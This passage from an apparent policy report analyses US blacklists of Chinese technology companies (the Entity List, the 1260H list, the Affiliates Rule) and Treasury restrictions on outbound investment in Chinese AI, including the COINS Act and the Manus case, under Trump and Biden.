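The chip rules apply to every company headquartered in China, but the United States also restricts some Chinese companies by name. The two main blacklists are the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes, and the Pentagon's 1260H list. Trump inherited both from Biden and kept them. His officials added dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but after he agreed to a trade truce with Beijing that autumn, BIS made no additions for more than a year.

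### How a company gets on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). BIS later widened the grounds for listing and gave listed organisations the right to ask for removal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

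To blacklist an organisation, officials now need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The standard is much lower than the one a prosecutor has to meet. Officials don't have to show that a company broke any law, and they can list it for what it might do in future.

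The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add or remove. Its members are the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury "where appropriate", according to *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Any member can propose a company. Commerce, which chairs the committee, circulates the proposal, and the committee normally has to vote within 30 days. Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president. BIS drafts the public notice once the decision is final, but the procedure sets no deadline for publishing it.

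Once a company is listed, suppliers need a licence to send it anything covered by American export rules. For most companies on the list, this includes ordinary goods, such as office computers, that other Chinese buyers can get without a licence. BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial, but between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved licences worth about $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and $42 billion for suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC, according to records that Congress released and Reuters reported. Companies do not use every licence they get, so actual sales were probably smaller.

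A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates takes 15 hours of work. Removal can be quick if the departments agree. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that BIS listed a Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, in October 2025 and removed it on 10 November. But a company whose request fails cannot appeal within BIS, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

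### The Pentagon's 1260H list

The 1260H list is named after a section of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2021, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. Trump had objected to other parts of the bill. The section requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. Companies qualify if China's armed forces control them or if they contribute to the country's defence industry, according to *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026). The second ground lets the Pentagon name private companies that mostly serve consumers.

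| | Entity List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of four or five departments | The Pentagon alone |
| What statute requires | The Export Control Reform Act permits a list and leaves the names to officials | The NDAA requires a new list every year |
| Main effect | Suppliers need a licence, usually refused | No contracts with the Pentagon |
| How to get off | Unanimous vote of the committee | A Pentagon decision or a lawsuit |

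The ban on Pentagon contracts with the listed companies took effect on 30 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A year later the Pentagon will also have to stop buying the companies' products through other suppliers. These bans matter little to an online retailer such as Alibaba. The damage to its reputation is probably worse, and some rules on American investment also refer to the list.

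The Trump administration published its first update to the Pentagon's annual list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, seventeen months after Biden's last one. The list grew from 134 companies to 188. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the robot maker Unitree (Stan 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). Alibaba denied any military role and threatened to sue, and Baidu called its listing baseless.

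Such lawsuits have had mixed results. In 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon from putting the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list, and the Pentagon dropped the case. In 2025 judges upheld the listings of DJI, which makes drones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

The Pentagon's update named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as military companies after BIS had approved chip sales to all three. The 1260H list does not bind BIS, so both decisions were lawful, but Chinese executives could reasonably have wondered which one reflected US policy.

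China retaliated on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials and the truck maker Oshkosh Defense. A Chinese spokesperson linked the ban directly to the Pentagon's update, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

### AI companies on the Entity List, 2019 to 2025

Trump's first administration made the Entity List a major tool against Chinese technology companies. It listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019 and another 46 affiliates that August, mainly accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security also applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei and its affiliates. No other Chinese company faced such a rule during that term, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2024), a tally by the Center for a New American Security.

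In October 2019 BIS listed 28 organisations for their part in China's repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. They included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and several leading AI companies of the time, such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS cited human rights rather than the military balance, but the effect on suppliers was the same as if it had listed the companies on military grounds.

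BIS then blacklisted SMIC and others. The listings took effect on 18 December 2020, the day of a press release, but BIS did not publish them in the Federal Register until four days later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Making Their Lists and Adding to Them Twice* warned that exporters who relied on the Register might have missed them. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to goods that SMIC needed for its most advanced chips, which helps explain the $42 billion in licences.

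Biden kept these companies on the list and added more for military uses of AI. BIS listed the AI chip designer Cambricon in December 2022, the server maker Inspur in March 2023, and the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads that October. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it listed Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of large language models, and said the company's research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu denied this and said the listing would make little difference. A year later, the company still raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

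Trump's second administration at first continued Biden's blacklisting of Chinese companies. On 25 March 2025 BIS added 80 organisations from several countries to its blacklist, 12 of them for developing advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips for customers close to China's military. The Takshashila Institution notes that six were subsidiaries of Inspur. Biden's officials had listed only the parent company, and the law firm Fredrikson describes the new listings as part of an effort to close loopholes.

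### How many companies each president listed

The CNAS tally, based on Federal Register notices, covers January 2017 to 30 August 2024. It counts each separately listed subsidiary and treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. For 2025, Caixin counted 54 Chinese additions in March, Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* (2025) gives 23 in September, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives 19 in October.

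| Period | Chinese additions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 259 | 5.4 |
| Biden, to 30 August 2024 | 412 | 9.5 |
| Trump, 20 January to 8 October 2025 | 96 | 11 |
| Trump, 9 October 2025 to 23 November 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 11 a month is approximate because the 2025 data come from different sources and some of the October entries may be addresses rather than companies. Biden's total omits his last months in office, when BIS added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, in a single day. Using a different method, the Business Standard's *Biden surpasses Trump's record for blacklisting Chinese entities* counts 319 additions under Biden by May 2024 and 306 in Trump's whole first term. That puts Biden ahead by 4%, compared with 59% in the first count.

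Until October 2025, Trump's officials added Chinese companies to blacklists at least as fast as Biden's had, but in fewer batches. They added none between late March and mid-September, while the US and China were negotiating over tariffs and rare earths.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS had to list each subsidiary separately on the Entity List, as CNAS (2023) explains. A listed Chinese company could therefore order through a new subsidiary, as long as the supplier did not know that the goods were going to the parent. By contrast, when the Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, the sanctions automatically cover any business in which that company owns at least half.

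BIS adopted a similar 50% test in the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. The rule covered companies at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. It also covered companies owned by some parties under Treasury sanctions (Ward, Townsend and colleagues, 2025, *Commerce Extends U.S. Export Control Restrictions to Affiliates of Parties*). Exporters had to count direct and indirect ownership and add together the stakes of different listed owners (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports Restricted to 29 More Entities*).

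Suppose two hypothetical companies, Redwood and Jade, are on the Entity List. Redwood owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 30% of a server maker. Jade owns another 20% of the server maker directly.

- **Holding company:** Redwood's 60% stake is above the threshold, so the rule covers it.
- **Server maker:** the holding company's 30% plus Jade's 20% comes to exactly 50%, so the rule covers it too.

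The holding company's whole 30% stake in the server maker counts because the rule already covers the holding company. Multiplying the two stakes (60% of 30%) would give Redwood only 18%, and the rule would not cover the server maker. Before the rule, a supplier could have sold to either business without an Entity List licence.

If Jade sold one percentage point of its stake, the total would fall to 49% and the automatic restriction would end. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) foresaw this, and its *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) calls a significant minority stake a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to investigate further. The rule thus moved much of the work from BIS to suppliers, who must trace the owners of private Chinese companies from patchy records.

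The rule also greatly increased the number of restricted companies. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) cites an estimate of 20,000 in China alone, about 200 times as many as BIS added by name in 2025. One of the best-known newly restricted companies was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. It belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company that Biden's officials had listed in December 2024. The Dutch government, citing concerns about Nexperia's management, took control of the company the day after the rule took effect. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, and carmakers began to run short of parts.

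### The truce

China responded to the Affiliates Rule in October 2025 with broad new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. On 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to ease the restrictions. China suspended its new controls for a year, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November. Commerce also paused other export control actions affecting China, according to Koren and Spicher.

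Both governments extended the arrangement for a short period in November 2026. BIS extended its suspension until 10 January 2027. On 9 November China extended its suspension of export bans on 16 American organisations by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. It also extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on 11 others on its "unreliable entity list", its version of a blacklist. The Chinese extension also covered some tariffs and port fees, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

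BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule without repealing it, so the rule will come back into force in January unless officials act first. This gives American negotiators some leverage, and it also means that suppliers have to keep checking who owns their customers.

The truce also stopped new listings. Koren and Spicher calculate that BIS added organisations to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It added none between 8 October 2025 and 23 November 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have added organisations about a dozen times in that period.

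In June 2026 Reuters reported that the interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, and that the administration was withholding the listings to avoid friction with Beijing (recounted in Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The administration can do this because a committee vote clears a listing for publication but does not require BIS to publish it.

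### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The freeze ended, at least partly, with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Treasury and Commerce had quarrelled over. Bessent's complaint that Commerce had "the pen" is a little puzzling given the voting rule. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department all wanted the company listed, and if the Treasury took part, they would have had three of the five votes. Either they never forced a vote, or they won one and Commerce did not publish the result.

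BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, hours after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. By then Commerce was under heavy pressure from Congress. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, had proposed a bill requiring Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days.

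One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Liang reports that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged IT equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security under a contract. The pledge shows a financial link between the two groups, but not that Apex moved any chips. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and has promised to "seek all legal avenues". It has fewer legal options here than against the Pentagon, since the main one is to ask the committee to remove Apex, which requires a unanimous vote.

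McGuire, the former Biden official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to cover foreign-made chips, such as most of Nvidia's. BIS replied that existing rules gave it authority over AI chips shipped anywhere, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS seems to have the better argument, because a week earlier it had kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration's listing may therefore depend on the part of a Biden rule that it kept when it repealed most of the rest.

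None of the seven companies has a Chinese address, and decisions on DeepSeek, CXMT and the others were still pending when The Jerusalem Post published *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist amid Nvidia investigation* that day. China extended its dual-use suspension the next day, so it evidently did not see the Megaspeed listing as a reason to end the truce.

### Whether a frozen list counts as continuity

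There is a reasonable case that the policy has continued despite the freeze, which has not helped any company that Biden listed. Huawei, SMIC, Inspur and Zhipu are all still on the Entity List, and their suppliers still need licences. BIS also still punishes violations. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in 2026, up to late June, concerned the Entity List.

But companies change faster than that. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time. If BIS stops making such changes, a listed company can in practice evade the list by registering a new name. The Affiliates Rule would have reduced this problem for subsidiaries, but BIS suspended it around the time it stopped adding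 names.

The delay matters more for CXMT than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek already needs a licence for advanced AI chips because it is Chinese, so a listing would mainly restrict its access to ordinary hardware and software. CXMT runs large memory factories, and a listing would require a licence for American tools and spare parts that it can now buy freely. The Commerce Department lets CXMT keep its American suppliers even though the Pentagon has put it on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Biden's officials also hesitated to list CXMT, leaving it out of the 140 companies they listed in December 2024.

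Supporters of the truce can also argue that the freeze was worthwhile because American factories depend on Chinese rare earths, and a few months of shortages could do more immediate harm than DeepSeek's purchases of office servers. Biden's officials had already made a similar trade in November 2023, when they removed a Chinese police forensics institute from the Entity List to get Beijing's help against fentanyl.

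Biden gave up one blacklist entry, whereas Trump's officials stopped almost all new ones. Their freeze has lasted thirteen months and held back more than 100 approved listings, so it looks more like a different policy than the ordinary diplomatic gesture that a two-month pause would have been. It also makes the list less useful for bargaining, because Beijing has learnt that it can stop new listings by threatening to withhold rare earths.

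### The three tests applied

The legal basis for both blacklists has carried over from Biden to Trump. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still used the same voting rules for the Entity List as under Biden, and the statute behind the 1260H list remains in force.

The blacklists now cover more companies. The Entity List includes the 96 Chinese entities added in 2025 and the Megaspeed group, and the 1260H list is about 40% longer than it was when Biden left office. The Affiliates Rule would have widened coverage far more, but it was in force for only six weeks.

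BIS has not kept up the practice of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, although it still enforces the old entries. The 1260H list shows more continuity. The Pentagon published its update late, but it did so during the truce and named some of China's largest companies. The NDAA probably helps explain the difference, since it requires an update every year, which makes a failure to publish harder to justify. No law requires Commerce to add companies to the Entity List in any given year.

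## Limits on American investment in Chinese AI

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies matters much less to investors than it once did. In November 2020 Trump banned Americans from owning shares in the companies on an earlier version of the list. Biden revised that ban in 2021 and later added a programme to restrict private investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. Trump kept this programme, and his Treasury has proposed making it far stricter. Of Biden's measures against Chinese AI, it has probably advanced the most under Trump.

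### The share bans of 2020 and 2021

Trump imposed the first ban in Executive Order 13959, using a list that a 1999 defence act required the Pentagon to draw up. The order named 31 companies at first, including Huawei, China Mobile and the chemicals group Sinochem, according to *Biden vs. Trump* (2024), a memo by the consulting firm The Asia Group. The Pentagon chose the companies and the Treasury enforced the ban, which caused some confusion because the two departments' lists did not always match. Three companies challenged their listings, and Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung won.

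In June 2021 Biden replaced most of this with Executive Order 14032. He kept Trump's declaration of a national emergency but had the Treasury choose the companies. He also added makers of surveillance technology, including technology that other governments used for repression. Companies on the Pentagon's list no longer automatically faced a financial penalty. When the Pentagon named Alibaba a military company in June 2026, the listing did not stop Americans from buying its shares in New York, as it would have under Trump's original order.

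Both bans covered publicly traded shares. But start-ups usually raise money privately, from venture capital firms that also give them advice and introductions, and those deals remained legal.

### Early bills and Biden's 2023 order

Congress tried to restrict private deals before Biden did. Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, proposed an interagency committee to screen American investments abroad for security risks. In the House, Republican Michael McCaul and Democrat Gregory Meeks wanted to restrict whole sectors, while Republican Andy Barr preferred sanctions on named companies. The Asia Group noted that none of these bills had become law by June 2024.

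On 9 August 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14105, declaring a national emergency over China's development of technology for the military, intelligence, surveillance and hacking. He told the Treasury to ban the most dangerous American investments in chips, quantum technology and AI, and to require reports on others. He named only China, Hong Kong and Macau.

The US Treasury argued in its final regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), that American investors bring management help, access to talent, and a reputation that attracts other investors, along with money. This was its answer to the objection that China has plenty of money of its own.

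Biden's order required the Treasury to take public comments before issuing its rule, whereas BIS can issue its chip rules without them. The Treasury held two rounds of comment and received about 100 letters. It published the final rule ten days after Trump won the 2024 election, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025, 18 days before Biden left office.

### How the Treasury rule works

The programme differs from export licensing because no official approves a deal in advance. Investors work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or unrestricted, and risk a penalty if they get it wrong. They must report a reportable deal within 30 days of completing it, and may receive only an acknowledgement. The Treasury can exempt a deal it considers to be in the national interest, and can force an investor to sell a banned stake.

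The rule applies to any "US person", which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies set up under American law, and anyone in the United States. American companies must also take reasonable steps to stop the foreign businesses they control from making banned investments.

A "covered transaction" is one in which a US person does any of the following with a Chinese company in the three sectors:

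- buys a stake in it, or a right to a stake later
- lends it money in return for a share of its profits or a say in choosing its board
- forms a joint venture with it, in any country
- builds or expands a business in China that will do the restricted work
- puts money into a foreign fund that is likely to make such investments, and then does.

The rule does not cover ordinary loans, shares that trade on an exchange, index funds, or passive stakes of up to $2 million in an investment fund. An American can also buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company no longer counts as Chinese afterwards.

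A company counts as Chinese if it is registered, headquartered or mainly managed in China, or is at least half owned by Chinese people or organisations. Investors can't avoid the rule by not asking, because the Treasury treats them as knowing whatever they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

For AI, the Treasury set these limits:

| What the Chinese company develops | Banned | Reportable |
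|---|---|---|
| A model trained with a large amount of computing | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | If designed only for that use, or if the company intends that use | If designed so that it can serve that use |
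| AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | No separate ban | If the company intends that use |

A reportable deal becomes a banned one if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or certain other American blacklists.

The limits dated quickly, as the example of DeepSeek's V3 model shows. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that the model uses for each token, or piece of text, and then by the number of tokens in its training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

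6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the level for a ban. When the rule took effect, an American could therefore have bought a stake in DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that most alarmed Washington that month, and only had to report the purchase, unless the company also met one of the military or surveillance tests. The limit would have worked better against a company that used a lot of computing power inefficiently.

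Biden's Treasury considered restricting investment in the whole Chinese AI sector but decided against it because the cost to the American economy would have been "significantly greater" and the restrictions would have covered AI with only civilian uses. Trump's Treasury has now proposed almost exactly the same restrictions.

### Trump's review and the COINS Act

On his first day back in office, Trump told the Treasury to assess whether to change or replace Biden's order. A month later, in a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy, he left the programme in force and said he would consider extending it to biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and other fields. *America First Investment Policy*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes the memorandum as part of an effort to isolate adversaries while offering better terms to investors from allied countries. In May 2025 the Treasury announced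 a faster review for some of those investors, according to Proskauer's *Treasury’s Latest Moves*.

Congress nearly wrote the programme into law in December 2024, but the spending bill that contained it collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. Congress succeeded a year later with the COINS Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of that year's bipartisan defence bill. *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, describes the act as Congress modifying a Biden programme. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, reads the act as a sign that investment screening is now a permanent part of American security regulation.

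The act also settled the old argument in the House by restricting investment by sector, as McCaul and Meeks had wanted, and letting the president sanction companies with significant operations in China's defence or surveillance industries, as Barr had wanted. The wording on those two industries closely follows Biden's 2021 order on shares.

Congress added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the programme and let the Treasury add more sectors after consulting congressional committees and the public, according to the press release reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Congress also extended the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, among others.

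The new legal basis matters more for the programme's survival than the new sectors do. Biden's order depended on a national emergency that lapses unless the president renews it every year, so a president could have ended the programme by doing nothing. Congress has since written the programme into the Defense Production Act, so only Congress can end it. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers relied on the same act, but only through an executive order, so Trump could end it without Congress.

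The statute secures the programme's existence more firmly than its coverage, because Congress left the Treasury to set the technical limits that decide which investments are banned and which only need a report. Pillsbury's chart comparing the old and new law shows that the 2025 rule bans every quantum investment it restricts, while the act lists quantum technology in both categories. The Treasury could therefore now require only a report for some quantum deals. A future administration could loosen the AI limits in the same way, although it would first have to propose the change and take comments.

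Trump's officials have enforced Biden's rule. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

### The proposed rule of October 2026

The Treasury proposed its new rule on 22 October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rule applies until the new one takes effect.

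| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ban or report, depending on computing power and use | Ban on investing in developers of any AI system |
| Biotechnology | Not covered, except for some AI models | Ban covering many activities |
| Chinese control without majority ownership | Counts only if the Chinese government has it | Counts if any Chinese person or organisation has it |
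| Pentagon's 1260H list | No effect | Turns reportable deals into banned ones |
| Americans who run foreign companies | Must stay out of banned deals | Must also report reportable deals that they direct |

The change to AI is the largest. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, an October 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, says that the Treasury dropped the computing limits because AI was advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. The proposed definition of an AI system, which the administration calls a "super intelligence" system, includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. By late 2026 the large majority of Chinese software start-ups were building such products, so the ban could cover most of the companies that an American venture capital firm would want to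 back.

Biotechnology was the Treasury's own addition. The Treasury proposed to ban investment in Chinese companies that use biological systems to make medicines, vaccines or biofuels, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group had expected it to begin by requiring reports, so that officials could learn about the industry, and to ban only a few military uses. The proposed ban also covers brain-computer interfaces, including those that need no surgery. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) points out that this part has no technical threshold.

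The Treasury also tightened the chip restrictions by banning investment in makers of high-bandwidth memory and some optical parts for AI data centres.

The link to the 1260H list partly restores the power over investors that the Pentagon had under Trump's 2020 order. It changes little for AI developers, because investment in them would be banned anyway. It matters more for makers of ordinary chips, because investors would otherwise only have to report deals with them. The link also covers a listed company's subsidiaries and affiliates.

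The duty on executives would reach well beyond American companies. For example, an American might run the investment arm of a Swiss electronics company. Under the current rule, she has to stay out of any deal that would be banned for an American company, so she can't negotiate it, edit its documents or vote on it. But she can approve a reportable deal without telling anyone. Under the proposal, she would have to report that deal to the Treasury herself. Some foreign companies may find it easier not to put Americans in such jobs.

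Accounts differ on whether the proposal would cover small investments. ABC News reports that it would apply only to investments above $50,000, while Inside BCI says that direct investments in brain-computer companies have no such exemption. The difference matters to individual investors but not to most venture capital firms.

### Manus under both rules

The most public test of the current rule has involved the start-up Manus. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it released an AI agent that could carry out tasks such as research and building websites. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, then led a $75 million investment in the company. The Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

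Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus did not develop AI as the rule defined it, because it was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Alibaba's. They also argued that Butterfly Effect was not really a Chinese company, because it was registered in the Cayman Islands and had staff in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China.

The wrapper argument was plausible but could have failed. The US Treasury's definition of an AI system includes software that runs on someone else's model, but a company develops such a system only if it does something like designing or substantially modifying the model. Manus fine-tuned some of its models, giving them extra training for its own purposes. The Treasury exempts most fine-tuning for a company's internal use, but Manus was selling a product. Even if Manus counted as a developer, the deal was reportable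 only if the system had been trained with more than 10²³ operations or had one of the uses listed in the rule. The rule does not separate a company's own training from the original developer's, so a lightly modified Alibaba model might have exceeded the threshold.

The second argument was weaker, because a Cayman registration doesn't exempt a company whose managers run it from Beijing, or one that is at least half Chinese-owned. Chinese citizens count as Chinese owners wherever they live, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents.

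In the summer of 2025, Manus laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way to get past the American restrictions. If Manus's managers ran the company from Singapore, it could still have counted as Chinese only under the ownership test.

Benchmark would probably lose on both points under the proposed rule. The rule treats agent software as an AI system no matter who trained the model, and it treats a company as Chinese if a Chinese citizen can direct its management "by contract, or otherwise". The location of the company's main business would also matter, not just the location of its managers. The deal, which at most had to be reported in 2025, would probably be banned even after Manus's move to Singapore. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wrote the wider test partly to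 prevent another deal like the one with Manus.

China then did more than the United States to cut Manus off from American investment. Meta bought the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion. American investment rules were not a major obstacle, because they exempt a purchase that leaves no Chinese owners and no Chinese company. But Beijing saw the sale as a loss of talent and technology, and on 27 April 2026 its main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo it.

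By June, Manus's early backers were planning to buy it back from Meta, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies were separating in August, when Manus told some users it would delete data they had created since the sale. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

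### Objections from investors

The most common objection is that Chinese companies can replace American money, and Manus's latest round supports it. The company raised more than six times as much as in Benchmark's round, and none of the investors named was an American firm. The Treasury accepted in 2024 that investors from other countries might fund companies that Americans were banned from funding. Its argument about advice and reputation partly answers the objection, but these matter much less to a famous start-up than to an unknown one.

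Another objection is that American money can draw a company out of China. Within months of Benchmark's investment, Manus had closed its Chinese offices, and by the end of the year Meta had bought it. A strict ban would have given its founders less reason to leave. This was a good argument until April 2026, when Beijing showed that it would reverse such a sale. American investors now can't count on taking a similar company out of China.

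Biotechnology investors complain instead that a ban could put American drug companies at a disadvantage, because European ones can still buy into Chinese research. Rhodium Group says the Treasury shares this worry and expects Washington to press its trading partners for similar rules. Biden tried and failed to persuade the G7 countries to adopt such rules in 2023. The trade group MichBio, in *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, raises questions about the effect on international partnerships and financing. WilmerHale expects more compliance work for funds and banks with business in China.

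Silicon Valley investors are divided over ties with China. Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, has argued against cutting them. *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund, a rival venture capital firm, compared the deal to funding the Russian space programme in 1972. Republican senators also attacked it. An American firm that backs a Chinese AI company therefore now risks its reputation at home, even if it faces no penalty.

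### How much American money still reaches Chinese AI

There is no good public total for American investment in Chinese AI. The best recent evidence is in the US Treasury's proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which mentions about 100 reports of chip and AI investments in the programme's first 21 months. That is about 57 a year, compared with the Treasury's upper estimate of 318. The Treasury did not give the value of these deals.

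The low number probably reflects a real decline in American investment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or about 57 a year. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Treasury's includes investments in chip companies, which must be reported even when the designs are basic, and leaves out AI deals below its thresholds. It also leaves out banned deals and deals that investors failed to report, though the Treasury says it has been monitoring both.

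Much more American money is in shares. The Asia Group cites a Treasury estimate that Americans held $322 billion of mainland Chinese and Hong Kong securities in December 2023. Only part of this was in companies that develop AI, and the programme exempts most of the total. The proposal would not change that. An American pension fund could still own shares in Alibaba, but an American company could not legally form a joint venture with Alibaba to build a chatbot.

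The exemption for publicly traded shares can be defended on the grounds that someone who buys Alibaba shares from another investor gives Alibaba no new money or advice. But a strong share price helps a company raise money later, and in 2020 Trump considered owning shares in some Chinese companies dangerous enough to ban.

### Whether technology rivalry limits Trump's deal-making

Rhodium Group concludes from the proposal that competition with China over technology is too important for Trump to bargain away, and that this will put "hard limits" on his dealmaking. It warns companies not to read his experiments with Beijing as permission to form partnerships in China.

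The best evidence for this is how far the Treasury went beyond what Congress required. Congress required a new rule, but did not require it to ban every kind of AI investment or to cover biotechnology. Bessent proposed both during the trade truce, while Commerce was holding back new blacklistings.

But some of the proposal reflects the statute more than Trump's own views. Days before the Treasury proposed to restrict investment in Russia, he had waived some sanctions on the country after a deal over diesel. He may also treat investment differently from other policies. The Asia Group observed in 2024 that in his first term he had been less transactional about investment than about trade or export controls. His approval of H200 sales fits that pattern, and is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on what he will bargain over.

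A narrower version of Rhodium's claim is more convincing. The investment programme is harder to trade away than the chip controls, because Congress requires it and the Treasury must consult the public before changing it. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule within days of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, but the Treasury could not lawfully do the same with the investment programme. Trump's officials could still offer Beijing exemptions for particular deals, or a milder final rule in March 2027.

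## Government testing of AI models

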